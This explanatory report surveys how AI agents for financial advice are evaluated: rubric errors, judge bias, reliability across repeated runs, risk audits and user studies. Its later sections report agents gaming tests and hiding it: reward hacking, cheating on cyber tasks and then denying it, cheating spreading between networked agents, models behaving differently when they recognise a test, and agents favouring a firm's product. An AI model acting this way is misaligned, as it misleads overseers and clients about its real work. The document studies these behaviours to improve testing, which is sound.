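Both are above 85%, so the agent concludes that Centene as a whole owed no rebate in either year and came closer to owing one in 2020. It adds that the minimum applies to individual plans, not to the whole company, and that at the end of those years Centene had recorded liabilities of $294 million and $238 million for plans that fell short. The answer passed every check and scored 100.

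The note matters more than its position suggests, because an insurer can exceed the minimum overall and still owe rebates. If an insurer has two plans, each with premiums of $100 million, and spends $95 million on one and $78 million on the other, its overall ratio is 86.5%, comfortably above the minimum. But the second plan is $2 million short of 80%, so its customers are due a rebate. Centene seems to have been in this position in both years, so someone asking whether any policyholders were owed money would need to be told that some were.

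The "if not" in the question suggests that the expert expected "no". The sample answer accordingly gave the company-wide result first and the exception second. An agent that began with "Yes, on some of its plans" would have put the legally relevant fact first but might have failed a dealbreaker. Full marks depended partly on guessing which of two defensible answers the expert had in mind.

The result also depends on the denominator. The agent used premiums alone, as Centene does when it defines the ratio. If the agent had included Centene's service revenue, the ratio for 2020 would have been 83.11%, below the 85% minimum. Knowing such conventions is part of an analyst's job, so the test can fairly require it, but the answer is then unique only among people who share the convention.

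Advisers face more cases in which competent people disagree. If the client with £18,500 in savings and a £96,000 mortgage inherited £10,000, one adviser might suggest paying down the mortgage, another putting the money into her pension, and a third keeping it as cash until she knows whether her job is safe. Each recommendation could be suitable if the adviser has good reasons and has asked the right questions.

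A question writer who needs a single answer must either drop this case or add facts until only one option is left. For instance, the mortgage could charge 6% while savings pay 3%, the lender could allow early repayment without a fee, and the client could have a secure job and not need the money for ten years. Paying down the mortgage would then be better than keeping the money in savings, and a few more facts would settle how it compares with the pension. But the agent would then be given facts that an adviser would have to find out, as in an exam, and the question would only test whether it can compare interest rates.

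A rubric could instead accept a range of answers. For the inheritance case, it could accept all three recommendations, require the agent to ask about job security, and fail any answer that puts the whole sum into one company's shares. Experts would have to agree on the limits of good advice rather than on one best answer, which is probably easier. But graders would also have to judge whether the agent's reasons are good enough, and they will agree on that less often than on a number.

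### Can a rubric or a model judge get it wrong?

A judge can apply a rubric perfectly and still give the wrong mark if the rubric is wrong. In *Finance AI benchmarks are misleading*, theagenticanalyst lists faults in the answer keys of finance tests. One key requires the agent to say both that expectations of higher earnings push a share index up and that earnings growth and share prices are negatively correlated, which an agent with a consistent view would struggle to do.

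Another grading key lists the global market for cash machines as $25.29 billion and two manufacturers' shares of it as 27% and 32%. Together they would then earn about $15 billion from cash machines, but the same key lists their actual revenue from that business as $2.6 billion each. The key gives points for including these impossible shares, which can be copied from a website, so an agent that does the calculation and leaves them out loses points.

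Adding judges doesn't fix this kind of error. They all use the same key, so a panel of three might agree on every answer and be wrong about the same ones. If 5% of a battery's keys are wrong, an agent that is always right can score no more than about 95%, and some of the agents just below it may have done well by making the same mistakes as the experts. A few wrong keys hardly affect the conclusion when an agent scores 46.8%, but they could decide the order of two agents at 93% and 95%.

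Model judges add errors of their own. Let p be the share of an agent's answers that are right, s the share of right answers that the judge passes, and f the share of wrong answers that it passes by mistake. The reported score is then

reported score = p × s + (1 − p) × f

With s at 95% and f at 10%, an agent that is right 60% of the time gets a reported score of 61%. But an agent that is right 95% of the time gets 91%, and one that is right 20% of the time gets 27%. The judge's errors therefore make good and bad agents look closer in accuracy than they are. Anyone who knows s and f can correct for this, but estimating them requires human experts to grade a sample of the same answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. Neither Bigeard and colleagues nor Vals AI gives these estimates for the Finance Agent Benchmark.

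The formula also assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes with every agent. Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026), who study how to grade investment reasoning before the outcome is known, warn that an unvalidated judge may reward long answers, a confident tone or imitation of the rubric. An agent that imitates the rubric makes the sort of points rubrics tend to contain, whether or not it has worked out that they apply. Rubrics that only give points for what an answer includes are especially vulnerable to this. An agent can list every possible risk and get the point for the one that matters, but the client then has to find that risk among twenty others.

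Contradiction checks and penalties for false statements reduce the problem, since an agent that says more has more chances to be wrong. But these measures don't penalise an answer that is long, accurate and useless to the client. A rubric for advice could penalise such an answer by asking the judge what the client would think the agent had told them to do.

Another remedy is to grade the working. *BigFinanceBench* (2026), from OpenAI and Rogo, a company that makes AI for financial firms, has 928 tasks and 15,656 rubric criteria, or about 17 per task. The criteria cover the choice of source, period, accounting definition and assumptions as well as the final answer. An agent that reaches the right figure because two errors cancel out will lose points, whereas a test of final answers would give it full marks. A supervisor also needs the working to check an agent's output. However, an agent may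 lose points for a sound method that the expert didn't think of.

### Comparing agents' work with professionals' work

A firm can learn little from an agent's score of 65% unless it knows what its own staff would score. FinGAIA (2025), a Chinese battery of 407 tasks from fields such as banking, insurance and fund management, also tested people. The best agent, ChatGPT, got 48.9% right, which was better than people without financial training but more than 35 points behind financial experts. These results are for 2025 models, and current ones would presumably do much better. AllMind describes a test called Deep FinResearch Bench that graded whole research reports written by agents and by professional analysts on a four-point scale. The analysts averaged 2.84 and the agents 2.31.

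OpenAI's GDPval (2025) is built entirely around such comparisons. It covers 44 occupations, including personal financial advisers, in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work and produced the finished document, spreadsheet or presentation for each. Other professionals from the same occupation then judged whether the agent's version or the human one was better, or whether they were equally good, without knowing which was which.

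In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with work that won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

This design uses professionals' work as the standard and does not require a single right answer. Two advisers can write different retirement plans, and a grader can prefer either or neither. However, the headline figure has important limits for a firm deciding whether to deploy an agent for financial advice.

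The 83% figure is an average over all 44 occupations, so it is weak evidence about financial advisers in particular. A score for advisers alone would be imprecise because each occupation has few tasks. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation. If an agent won or tied on four of the five tasks for advisers, the 95% Wilson interval for its true rate would be about 38% to 96%. Even with the full set's 30 tasks per occupation, 24 wins or ties would give an interval of 63% to 90%.

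A win rate also measures only how often the agent's work was at least as good as the human's, not how bad the rest was. A loss over a clumsy chart counts the same as a loss over a made-up pension in a client's plan. An agent could match or beat human advisers in 83 of 100 comparisons and still make a ruinous mistake in three of the other 17. A firm would also want to know how often the human advisers made such mistakes.

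The professional who writes a GDPval task gives the agent a brief and any files it needs, and the agent gets one attempt. The work is more like drafting from a colleague's well-prepared file than like meeting a client for the first time.

BankerToolBench is a stricter test, in which agents prepare the spreadsheets and presentations that a senior banker would ask a junior one for. The best model tested, GPT-5.4, met a little over half of the rubric criteria, but investment bankers judged none of its outputs ready to send to a client. Partial credit helps developers measure progress, but it doesn't show whether a bank could use the work.

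### OpenAI's test of personal finance

Most expert-written tests in finance are about companies and markets. An exception is the internal benchmark OpenAI reported in *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), its announcement that American users could connect their bank accounts to the chatbot. More than 50 finance professionals graded ChatGPT's answers on difficult personal finance tasks. GPT-5.5 Thinking, the default model for the feature, scored 79 out of 100, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.5.

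OpenAI describes the score as a weighted combination of answer quality, as graded by experts, and accuracy, but doesn't give the weights. With equal weights, a score of 79 could mean 90 for quality and 68 for accuracy, or the reverse. The difference would matter a lot to a user with savings at stake. OpenAI also hasn't published the tasks, the number of tasks, the rubrics, how often the graders agreed, or what a human adviser would score. Without the number of tasks, nobody outside the company can tell whether the 3.5-point gap between the two models is due to chance.

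For the same reasons, Origin's comparison of 82.5 with its 98.3% on exam-style questions has little value. The first is a composite mark for written answers, and the second is the share of questions answered correctly.

An example in the announcement shows why quality and accuracy should have separate scores. A user asks for help saving a bit more over the next few months. Using the connected accounts, ChatGPT lists the user's spending from 1 February to 9 May, suggests monthly limits, and adds up savings of about $705 a month. The plan is clear, friendly and specific, and the addition is correct. But the spending covers 98 days, or about 3.2 months, so readers can check the savings against what the user was actually spending.

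| | Actual spending per month | Suggested limit | Saving from the limit | Saving claimed in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining | $500 | $450 | $50 | $200 |
| Shopping | $390 | $300 | $90 | $200 |
| Transport | $450 | $400 | $50 | $150 |
| Groceries | $665 | $540–650 | $15–125 | $125 |
| Subscriptions | $130 | Cancel one or two | $30 | $30 |
| Total | | | $235–345 | $705 |

A user who kept to every limit would save at most about half the amount promised in the plan. Even if all the spending had taken place before May, the total would be under $500. The plan also calls for an automatic transfer of $500 a month into savings, so someone who followed it exactly could run short by at least $150 a month.

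OpenAI may have written this example for the announcement, and nothing suggests that it was one of the benchmark's tasks. A busy grader might still mark such an answer highly. To find the mistake, the grader has to divide each amount by 3.2, and the answer gives no reason to do so. A rubric could check that the savings follow from the limits, but only if its author had anticipated this error.

### How often experts agree

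The three main tests leave different things to their experts.

| | Finance Agent, version 2 | GDPval | OpenAI's personal finance benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the tasks | Finance experts, to Vals AI's criteria | Professionals in each occupation | Not published |
| Who graded the answers | Three model judges | Professionals in the same occupation | More than 50 finance professionals |
| Human results on the same tasks | Not published | Yes, one professional's work per task | Not published |
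| Agreement between graders | Not published | 71% between human experts | Not published |

In GDPval, two experts judging the same pair of outputs agreed 71% of the time. A model judge that OpenAI built for the same task agreed with the experts 66% of the time. The model judge looks like a reasonable substitute by this comparison, though the gap is small partly because the experts often disagreed with each other.

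A simple calculation gives an idea of what 71% means. Ignore ties, and suppose that one of the two outputs is really better and that each expert independently picks it with probability q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71

which gives a q of about 0.82. An agent whose work was better every single time would then still lose about 18 comparisons in 100. Ties make the real picture more complicated, but scores in the 80s may say as much about the graders as about the agents.

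Disagreement about financial advice often doesn't mean that anyone made a mistake, because two good advisers can prefer different plans for the same client. The calculation, however, counts every disagreement as an error. An agreement rate doesn't distinguish errors from reasonable differences in judgment, so a firm that runs its own comparison should ask its graders for reasons as well as verdicts. For example, one adviser might reject the agent's report because it is too long, and another because it leaves out the client's car loan. Their verdicts agree, but only the missing loan is a reason to keep the agent away from clients.

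## Repeated runs, altered conditions and rare failures

Even if graders agree on every answer, an agent's average score doesn't show how its failures are distributed. Suppose two agents each get 90% of net worth snapshots right. One always fails on the tenth of clients who own property abroad, while the other has a one-in-ten chance of getting any client's total wrong. A firm could use the first agent safely by giving clients with foreign property to a human assistant, but it would have to check everything the second produces. A tester has to run each task more than once to tell the two agents apart.

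### Succeeding on every attempt

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed a measure of this kind of reliability. In their battery, an agent does customer service for an imaginary shop or airline, with a language model playing the customer. The grader compares the final database with the only correct result and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. The measure, pass^k, is the chance that the agent succeeds on all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. If the agent tries a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

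C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. An agent that prepares the same snapshot correctly in six of eight attempts has an average of 75%. Its chance of three successes out of three is C(6, 3) ÷ C(8, 3), or 20 ÷ 56, which is 36%. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and here it would be 100% for three attempts. That measure suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out the attempt that worked. An adviser with three different totals for one client has no such test.

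Two later batteries, *IDA-Bench* (2025) for data analysis and *E-Bench* (2026) for tasks that change records in software products, also report success across repeated runs. The last column of the table shows what pass^k would be if every task were equally hard for the agent.

| Battery and agent | Average | Attempts (k) | Succeeded on all k | If tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (shop), GPT-4o | 61% | 8 | about 25% | 2% |
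| IDA-Bench, DeepSeek-V3 | 25% | 3 | 5% | 2% |
| E-Bench, Kimi-K3 | 74% | 3 | 59% | 40% |

The agents did better than the figures in the last column because their failures were concentrated on some of the tasks. Kimi-K3 succeeded in every run on 59% of the E-Bench tasks, in some runs on 29%, and in none on 12%. A firm could learn not to give the agent the tasks it always fails. The tasks it sometimes fails are harder to identify, because a successful trial run would suggest that the agent can do them.

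A firm that prepares each snapshot only once might reasonably care more about the average, which gives the expected number of errors. Repeated success matters more when the same job recurs every month, or when two clients in the same position should get the same answer.

Mistakes also accumulate over long jobs. If a pension transfer involves 20 independent tasks and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, the chance of a transfer with no mistakes is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. To get 95% of transfers entirely right, the agent would need to succeed on 99.74% of tasks. The same error rate is less of a problem if the 20 tasks are snapshots for 20 different clients, because the firm should expect one wrong snapshot on average and can still use the other 19.

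### What a test with no failures can show

Serious errors may be too rare to appear in a test at all. A perfect result still leaves some room for them, and the amount is easy to calculate. If the agent's true failure rate is f, its chance of passing n independent tasks is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

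(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 12 tasks, 0.05^(1/12) is 0.779, so f is about 22%. An agent with this failure rate would still get a perfect score on a suite the size of Milsom's one time in 20.

| Tasks passed, with no failures | Failure rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 tasks, dividing 3 by the number of tasks gives nearly the same answer. The tester also has to count every failure. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 tasks if none fail and 473 if one does. A developer who sees a task fail and then removes it as unfair is claiming more certainty than the test provides.

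A battery of about 3,000 tasks is large but feasible. Experts' time cost $25.66 per question in the Finance Agent Benchmark, so expert answers to 2,995 similar questions would cost about $77,000. The bigger difficulty is that the formula assumes the tasks are independent and representative of the work, and tasks in batteries are seldom either.

Running 12 tasks 25 times each produces 300 results from at most 12 independent tasks. Leaving out a type of client also weakens the bound on the failure rate. Suppose an agent passes all 299 tasks about clients with simple finances, but one in ten of the firm's clients has complicated finances. The results are compatible with a failure rate of 1% on simple cases and any rate on complicated ones, so the overall rate could be as high as 10.9%.

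Failures in live work also tend to cluster. One outdated tax allowance in an agent's instructions can cause errors in the file of every client it applies to on the same day. Agents that share a workspace can also pick up each other's faults. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, linked agents in networks of 256 and found that 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A firm that tested one agent alone and then deployed 50 together could see far more failures than the test suggested.

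### Reliability as something separate from accuracy

Engineers who certify aircraft or nuclear plants don't rely on average success. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed from their practice to define 12 measures for agents, in four groups:

- **Consistency:** whether the agent gets the same result, takes similar steps and uses similar resources when it repeats a task.
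- **Robustness:** how much accuracy drops when the tester rewords the instructions, makes tools fail or changes data formats.
- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how bad the consequences are.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models did 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA battery and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from the widely used τ-bench. An earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Each agent did every task five times with the original wording. The researchers also gave it five paraphrases of each task and reran the tasks with faults injected at a probability of 20%.

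Over those two years of releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run, and small models were frequently at least as consistent as large ones. Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats. They coped less well when the instructions were reworded without changing the meaning.

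The formula for consistency may make progress look slower than it was. It scores each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that fails all five times scores 1, the maximum, and an agent that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36. A new model that usually succeeds at a task the old model always failed therefore looks less consistent, though any firm would prefer it. This is a reason to report consistency alongside accuracy, as Rabanser and colleagues do.

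Their results on confidence matter to firms that want to check only the doubtful cases. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence is closer to how often they are right. But an agent that gives 90% confidence for every snapshot and gets 90% of them right is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence still doesn't help a firm choose which ones to check. That requires discrimination, meaning higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models had got worse.

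Newer models broke fewer rules, and severe violations were rare. The most common violation in every model was an incorrect charge or refund. This is discouraging for finance, but 26 airline tasks are weak evidence about financial work, and a model judge identified the violations. The researchers also used only one harness for each battery.

They conclude that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. They think agents should have to be more reliable as they are given more autonomy.

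### Putting risk before accuracy

Chen and colleagues (2025) made a similar case for finance. According to *FinVault* (2026), a security test for financial agents, they argued that completion rates do not reflect that some failures do more harm than others. They proposed risk-centred audits that would stress-test agents for invented information and vulnerability to manipulative prompts. *Empowering Real-World* (2025), a survey of agents in industry, describes a stress test for financial agents at three levels: the model, the workflow and the whole system. For example, a model might invent a tax allowance, the workflow might pass it on without a check, and the system might then apply it to every client at once.

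An agent that completes more tasks can still cause larger losses. Suppose one agent completes 97 tasks in 100. Two of its failures are formatting errors that cost £20 each to fix, and the third irreversibly sends £40,000 of a client's pension to the wrong fund provider. Another agent completes 92 tasks, and all eight of its failures are £20 formatting errors. The first agent's failures could cost up to £40,040, compared with £160 for the second. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) likewise argues that in finance, an agent's mistakes in choosing tools, using permissions or escalating a problem can matter more than how fluent its final answer is.

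The most serious failures are the hardest for a risk-centred audit to count. After 100 tasks without a disaster, an auditor still can't rule out a disaster rate of 3%, which would be intolerable for pension transfers. Auditors can find dangerous failures more efficiently with deliberately difficult tasks, but the failure rate on those tasks is not the rate in ordinary work. They must also measure accuracy, because an agent that refused every request would cause no wrong transfers. It seems sensible to set a limit on severe failures first, then compare accuracy only among the agents that stay within it.

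### Changing the wording, the data or the firm's interest

Auditors can change the wording of a task as well as the client's details. The agent should give the same answer whether an adviser asks "Can this client afford to retire at 60?" or "Is retirement at 60 affordable for this client?"

*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) includes a related test in which models audited trading records. On 12 ordinary tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.3% and GPT-5.5 averaged 85.0%. Eight harder tasks invited claims that the records didn't support, such as that a strategy was profitable. The models often still spotted mechanical evidence such as edits to risk limits, but they were less reliable when the wording invited an unsupported claim. The 240 calls on these harder tasks covered only eight tasks, so they are better evidence about those tasks than about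 auditing in general.

Data quality is harder to test well. The faults that Rabanser and colleagues injected, such as tools that time out, are mostly obvious when they occur, which may be why most agents handled them. A 14-month-old pension statement produces no error message. In *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025), which covers 29 kinds of financial task, models had difficulty with calculations when distracting text surrounded the figures. The same battery put models under pressure over several turns of conversation. Their behaviour broke down early under one kind of pressure and deteriorated gradually under another, while a third kind had relatively little effect. A client who asks an adviser four times for a riskier fund is also applying pressure, and a test with a single question would miss the effect.

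Auditors should compare results case by case, since totals can hide changes. If rewording the instructions makes an agent fail ten client snapshots it had passed and pass ten it had failed, the results for 20 clients have changed, but accuracy is the same and a robustness score based on accuracy is perfect.

The same method can test for conflicts of interest. For example, a client with a £142,000 pension might be choosing between two funds that differ only in their charges, which are 0.2% a year for an outside fund and 1.2% for the firm's own. If both earn 5% a year before charges, the cheaper fund leaves the client about £63,000 better off after 20 years. The tester runs each case twice, once with neutral instructions and once with a line telling the agent that the firm earns more from its own fund. A good agent recommends the cheaper fund both times. If an agent recommends the firm's fund,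 the tester can check whether it discloses the conflict.

Because agents vary between runs, some recommendations will change even if the extra line has no effect. Suppose that in 100 pairs, adding the line coincides with a switch to the firm's fund in 12 and away from it in three. If the line had no effect, switches in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. That would be fairly good evidence of a bias that a score for financial knowledge would never reveal. The instructions in such a test need to resemble the firm's real ones, since an agent may respond differently to a crude order to favour the firm than to a sales target buried in a long policy document.

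### When an agent cheats on the test

All of these measures depend on a pass meaning that the agent did the work. Agents sometimes satisfy the grader in an unintended way instead, which researchers call cheating or reward hacking. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, explains that a test may then not measure what its designers think it does. Comparisons also become unfair, because a model that follows the intent of the instructions loses to one that uses a loophole.

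Cheating can raise scores substantially. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Removing passes that involved cheating lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but did not end it, and for four models at least one of the stricter instructions increased it. Financial tasks may offer fewer loopholes, so this evidence does not justify subtracting 15 points from a finance score.

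Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures cheating on more ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. With differences this wide, two agents with the same score on a finance battery could have done very different amounts of real work.

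An agent that cheats in a test may also cheat on the job. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that cheating could mislead users where success is hard to verify, as it is in financial advice. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it. Testers therefore need to read a sample of the logs, including those of successful runs, rather than rely on asking the agent whether it cheated.

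### When a model recognises the test

A model that infers it is being tested may behave differently. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes such recognition as one of the difficulties in overseeing new models. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that, in a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models.

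How much recognising a test improves a model's behaviour may vary between models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small and tentative experiment that added a line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7% of runs, while its predecessor's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

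*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, found a gap in the other direction. All six models it examined did worse in safety tests than in comparable decisions in real use. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the test shifted its results substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose shifted them the opposite way. Testers therefore can't correct for a model recognizing a test by subtracting the same number of points from every score.

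The threat is probably greatest for tests of conduct. A model that detects a test, for example because the client is called "Test Client 7", still has to work out the capital gains. But detecting the test can more easily change whether it discloses a conflict of interest or admits that it couldn't open a file, because these are partly matters of choice.

### Replaying real conversations

Starting from real use can make tests both harder for models to recognise and more representative. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took people's conversations with an existing OpenAI model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They then counted bad behaviour in the replies and compared the forecast with what happened after release. They analysed about 1.3 million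 conversations across four releases. The new models showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely in these simulations as in real use.

The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a behaviour's frequency changed by at least half, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Its estimates of the actual rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, it predicted 1.7 cases of one kind of cheating per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Overall, it was no more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, but it was more accurate for most behaviours that changed substantially.

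An advice firm could do the same with its own past requests, with clients' permission, and would get tasks in their natural proportions, including the messy ones. OpenAI's results are only a rough guide to how well this would work, because the researchers left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, which would hold most of an adviser's material. The method also replays only one reply at a time. If the new agent asks a client about a debt that the old one ignored, the record contains no answer, and the firm would need a real person to supply it.

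## Studies with real users asking the questions

People who write task batteries know what information an agent needs and put it in the prompt or a file, but clients often don't know what to provide. Suppose the client with £18,500 in savings asks a chatbot where to invest it, when the more useful question is whether to invest at all. She doesn't mention her £7,200 car loan because she thinks of it as a separate matter. The chatbot advises her to keep six months' spending in cash and put any remainder in a stock fund, but she remembers only the stock fund. Any of these mistakes can lead to a bad result, even if the model would have answered a complete prompt perfectly.

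Saturn and Which? used questions that consumers ask, but their own staff asked them and people who knew the subject graded the answers. Other researchers have brought in members of the public.

### The questions people write about money

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 American adults to write three messages to an AI adviser. Participants described their finances in the first, then used the other two to ask how much to spend over the coming year and how to divide their savings between stocks and safer options. The researchers kept 952 people's messages after removing those that seemed AI-generated or too vague. Removing the vague messages presumably excluded some of the clients who would be hardest to advise.

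The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only 34% included a dollar amount. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* gives a typical request from someone asking where to invest $50 now and $25 a month after that. The request doesn't mention the person's age, income or debts.

To see where the advice would lead, the researchers simulated 1,000 lives from age 22 to 89. Each simulated year had four steps:

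- A program picked the messages of a real person with a similar age, income and employment status, and replaced any figures in them with the simulated person's.
- GPT-5.2 replied in up to 200 words.
- A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, converted the reply into dollar amounts to spend, save and invest.
- The program drew that year's pay, job changes and market returns at random, using patterns from American data.

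In one case, a simulated 26-year-old with $62,223 after tax was matched with messages from a 25-year-old who wanted to go out more without sacrificing savings. GPT-5.2 suggested automatic investing and a separate account for fun. GPT-5 Mini converted this advice into $44,378 for spending, $12,445 for stock funds and $5,400 for safer assets.

Choukhmane and colleagues compared the results with what the respondents said they did with their own money, and with the best plan under a standard economic model of lifetime saving. They also wrote an "academic" prompt, in which they supplied all the figures, stated their assumptions about taxes and returns, and told GPT-5.2 to act as a professional trained in lifetime planning.

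The general advice was good. A third of the respondents owned no stocks, and more than a fifth of every age group had less than $10,000. But nearly all the simulated people who followed the advice owned diversified stock funds and had saved more than $10,000 by the age of 30. From around 45, they also held less in stocks as they aged. The model often raised topics people had left out. About 84% of its replies discussed keeping money within easy reach, which only 6% of respondents had mentioned. A model can do this for a topic that matters to almost everyone, but it can't account for a client's particular circumstances, such as a car loan, if the client doesn't mention them.

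The advice after a job loss was much weaker. Income fell by about half, and GPT-5.2's advice cut spending by a similar proportion, even for people with plenty of savings. In the economic model, spending barely falls because people draw on their savings. GPT-5.2's retirement advice was also cautious, and more than 98% of the withdrawals it recommended were 4% of savings or less.

With the academic prompt, the cut in spending after a job loss was smaller and ended sooner. Adding the missing figures to people's own messages hardly changed the response to job loss, so the improvement seems to have come mainly from how the researchers framed the question. A firm could put similar framing into its agent's instructions so that clients wouldn't need to think of it. Under either prompt, though, the model mostly let market movements change the share of stocks in a portfolio instead of restoring the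 original balance.

### Who gets which advice

The researchers then reran the simulation using only one group's messages at a time, with the same random events for each group.

| Whose messages | Average wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People with at least one wrong answer in a five-question financial literacy test, compared with people who got all five right | $46,000 (4.1%) lower | Less in stocks |
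| People who had not recently used AI for financial advice, compared with people who had | $100,000 (5.7%) lower | Less saving |
| Women, compared with men | $60,000 (4.1%) lower | Less in stocks |

The percentages appear to come from a separate calculation using logarithms, which would explain why 4.1% appears with two different dollar amounts. University articles about the study round the figures differently. Vereckey gives roughly $50,000 for both women and less literate users, while Blumberg (2026), in *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*, gives nearly $60,000 for women.

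A lower figure here doesn't always mean worse advice. People with less in stocks can expect less wealth but also take less risk, and some of them may have asked for that. Giving different advice in response to the same message is harder to justify, so the researchers tested for it by randomly adding "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to messages that did not reveal the writer's gender. The recommended share in stock funds was 0.96 percentage points lower for messages written by women, regardless of the label, and the female label lowered it by another 0.54 points, regardless of who wrote the message. Labels for race had no clear effect.

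So about a third of this gap came from the model and two-thirds from what people wrote. Vereckey applies the same split to the gap in wealth at 60, but the experiment measured only the advice given in a single year. An auditor could find the effect of the label by editing the prompts in an ordinary battery, but would need prompts written by men and women themselves to find the larger effect of what people wrote.

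No single user could notice a gap of this size between men and women, because the recommended share in stocks also varied when the researchers sent the same person's messages five times. The median standard deviation was 6.5 points. Over many years and users, this random variation largely averages out, but the gap remains.

### What simulated lives can show

Choukhmane and colleagues stress that they measured the effect of following the advice, not of receiving it. They did not observe anyone's decisions. The simulation is still useful for comparing advice because it can follow small differences over decades. A trial that tracked real people from age 22 to 60 would take 38 years, and the AI model being tested would be obsolete long before the trial ended.

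The simulation leaves out much of what would determine whether chatbots make people richer. Simulated people never misread a reply or panic when the market falls. If a respondent had misremembered their savings, the program replaced the mistake with a correct figure. Simulated people also cannot borrow, so the results don't show whether following the advice on debt would help, although "debt" was one of the most prominent words in the messages. The results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, so they are less likely to be specific to one model.

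One experiment gives some idea of how closely people follow such advice. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide an imaginary pension among 11 products. The participants then saw an AI's recommended portfolio and could revise their own. Some saw an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo and others a cautious one from GPT-4o, both 2024 models. Everyone could earn a bonus based on how their portfolio did in a simulation.

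The difference between the two groups' average portfolios was 37% of the difference between their recommendations (95% interval, 30% to 43%). It would have been 100% if everyone had copied the recommendation. About four in five participants changed something, and those who did moved roughly halfway towards the recommendation. The advice changed how much risk people took but did not detectably improve the return they could expect for that risk. Although 27% of participants thought their original portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, this was true for only 3%.

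A simulation that assumes people follow advice fully may therefore overstate its effect, at least at first. If people closed 37% of the remaining distance to the recommendation every year, their portfolios would reflect 75% of the difference between the recommendations after three years (1 − 0.63³). But Choi and colleagues tested only one round, and people who resist advice once may keep resisting it.

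### Medical chatbots, alone and with people

The best evidence on what goes wrong in conversation comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Oxford with 1,298 British adults. Each participant read one or two of ten short descriptions of an illness and imagined having it. They listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

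The trial had four arms, with 600 responses in each. Participants in three arms used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
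| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing care and were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users.

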